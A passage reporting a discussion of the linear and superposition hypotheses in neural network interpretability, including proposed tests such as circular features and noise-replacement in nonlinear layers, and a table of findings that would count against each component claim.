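In the discussion below the essay, a reader noted that existing methods can't tell whether the strong hypothesis is false or is true of features that people can't interpret. Another reader asked what experiment could, even in principle. Smith suggested looking for a structure, such as a circular feature, that clearly does something in the network but doesn't fit a description in terms of single directions. He admitted that a defender could describe circular features in terms of directions by adding enough complications, or could rescue the hypothesis by using "feature" more vaguely, which he called a common move.

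A reader then asked whether the nonlinear layers of a transformer were already a counterexample. Smith answered that, on the view he was criticizing, these layers mostly manipulate linear features, and the rest of what they do is noise. This can be tested by replacing that remainder with the remainder from an unrelated input. If it is noise, the model's output should barely change.

Redefining "feature" can be legitimate. For example, counting a circle as one two-dimensional feature may describe the network better. But this definition gives up the claim that each feature has one direction, and it replaces seven overlapping features for the days of the week with one that needs no superposition. Anyone who adopts it should therefore recalculate the evidence for overcompleteness and say what new result the definition predicts.

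### What would count against each claim

The findings below would be evidence against the component claims, provided that researchers had first tested the assumption in the last column.

| Claim | Finding that would count against it | Assumption to test first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linearity | Adding two feature directions to an activation has a very different effect from an input that contains both features | The two directions are accurate |
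| Sparsity | Activations are no easier to describe sparsely than Gaussian data with the same covariance | The SAE can find sparse structure in similar synthetic data |
| Overcompleteness | A method limited to $d$ directions captures more than $d$ independently varying properties as well as any wider dictionary does | The wider dictionary recovers extra features when they exist |
| Functional role | Editing the features has no predictable effect on the output | Later layers are not compensating for the edit |
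| Completeness | The model needs the unexplained part of its activations, however wide the dictionary | The encoder and L0 are not causing the error |
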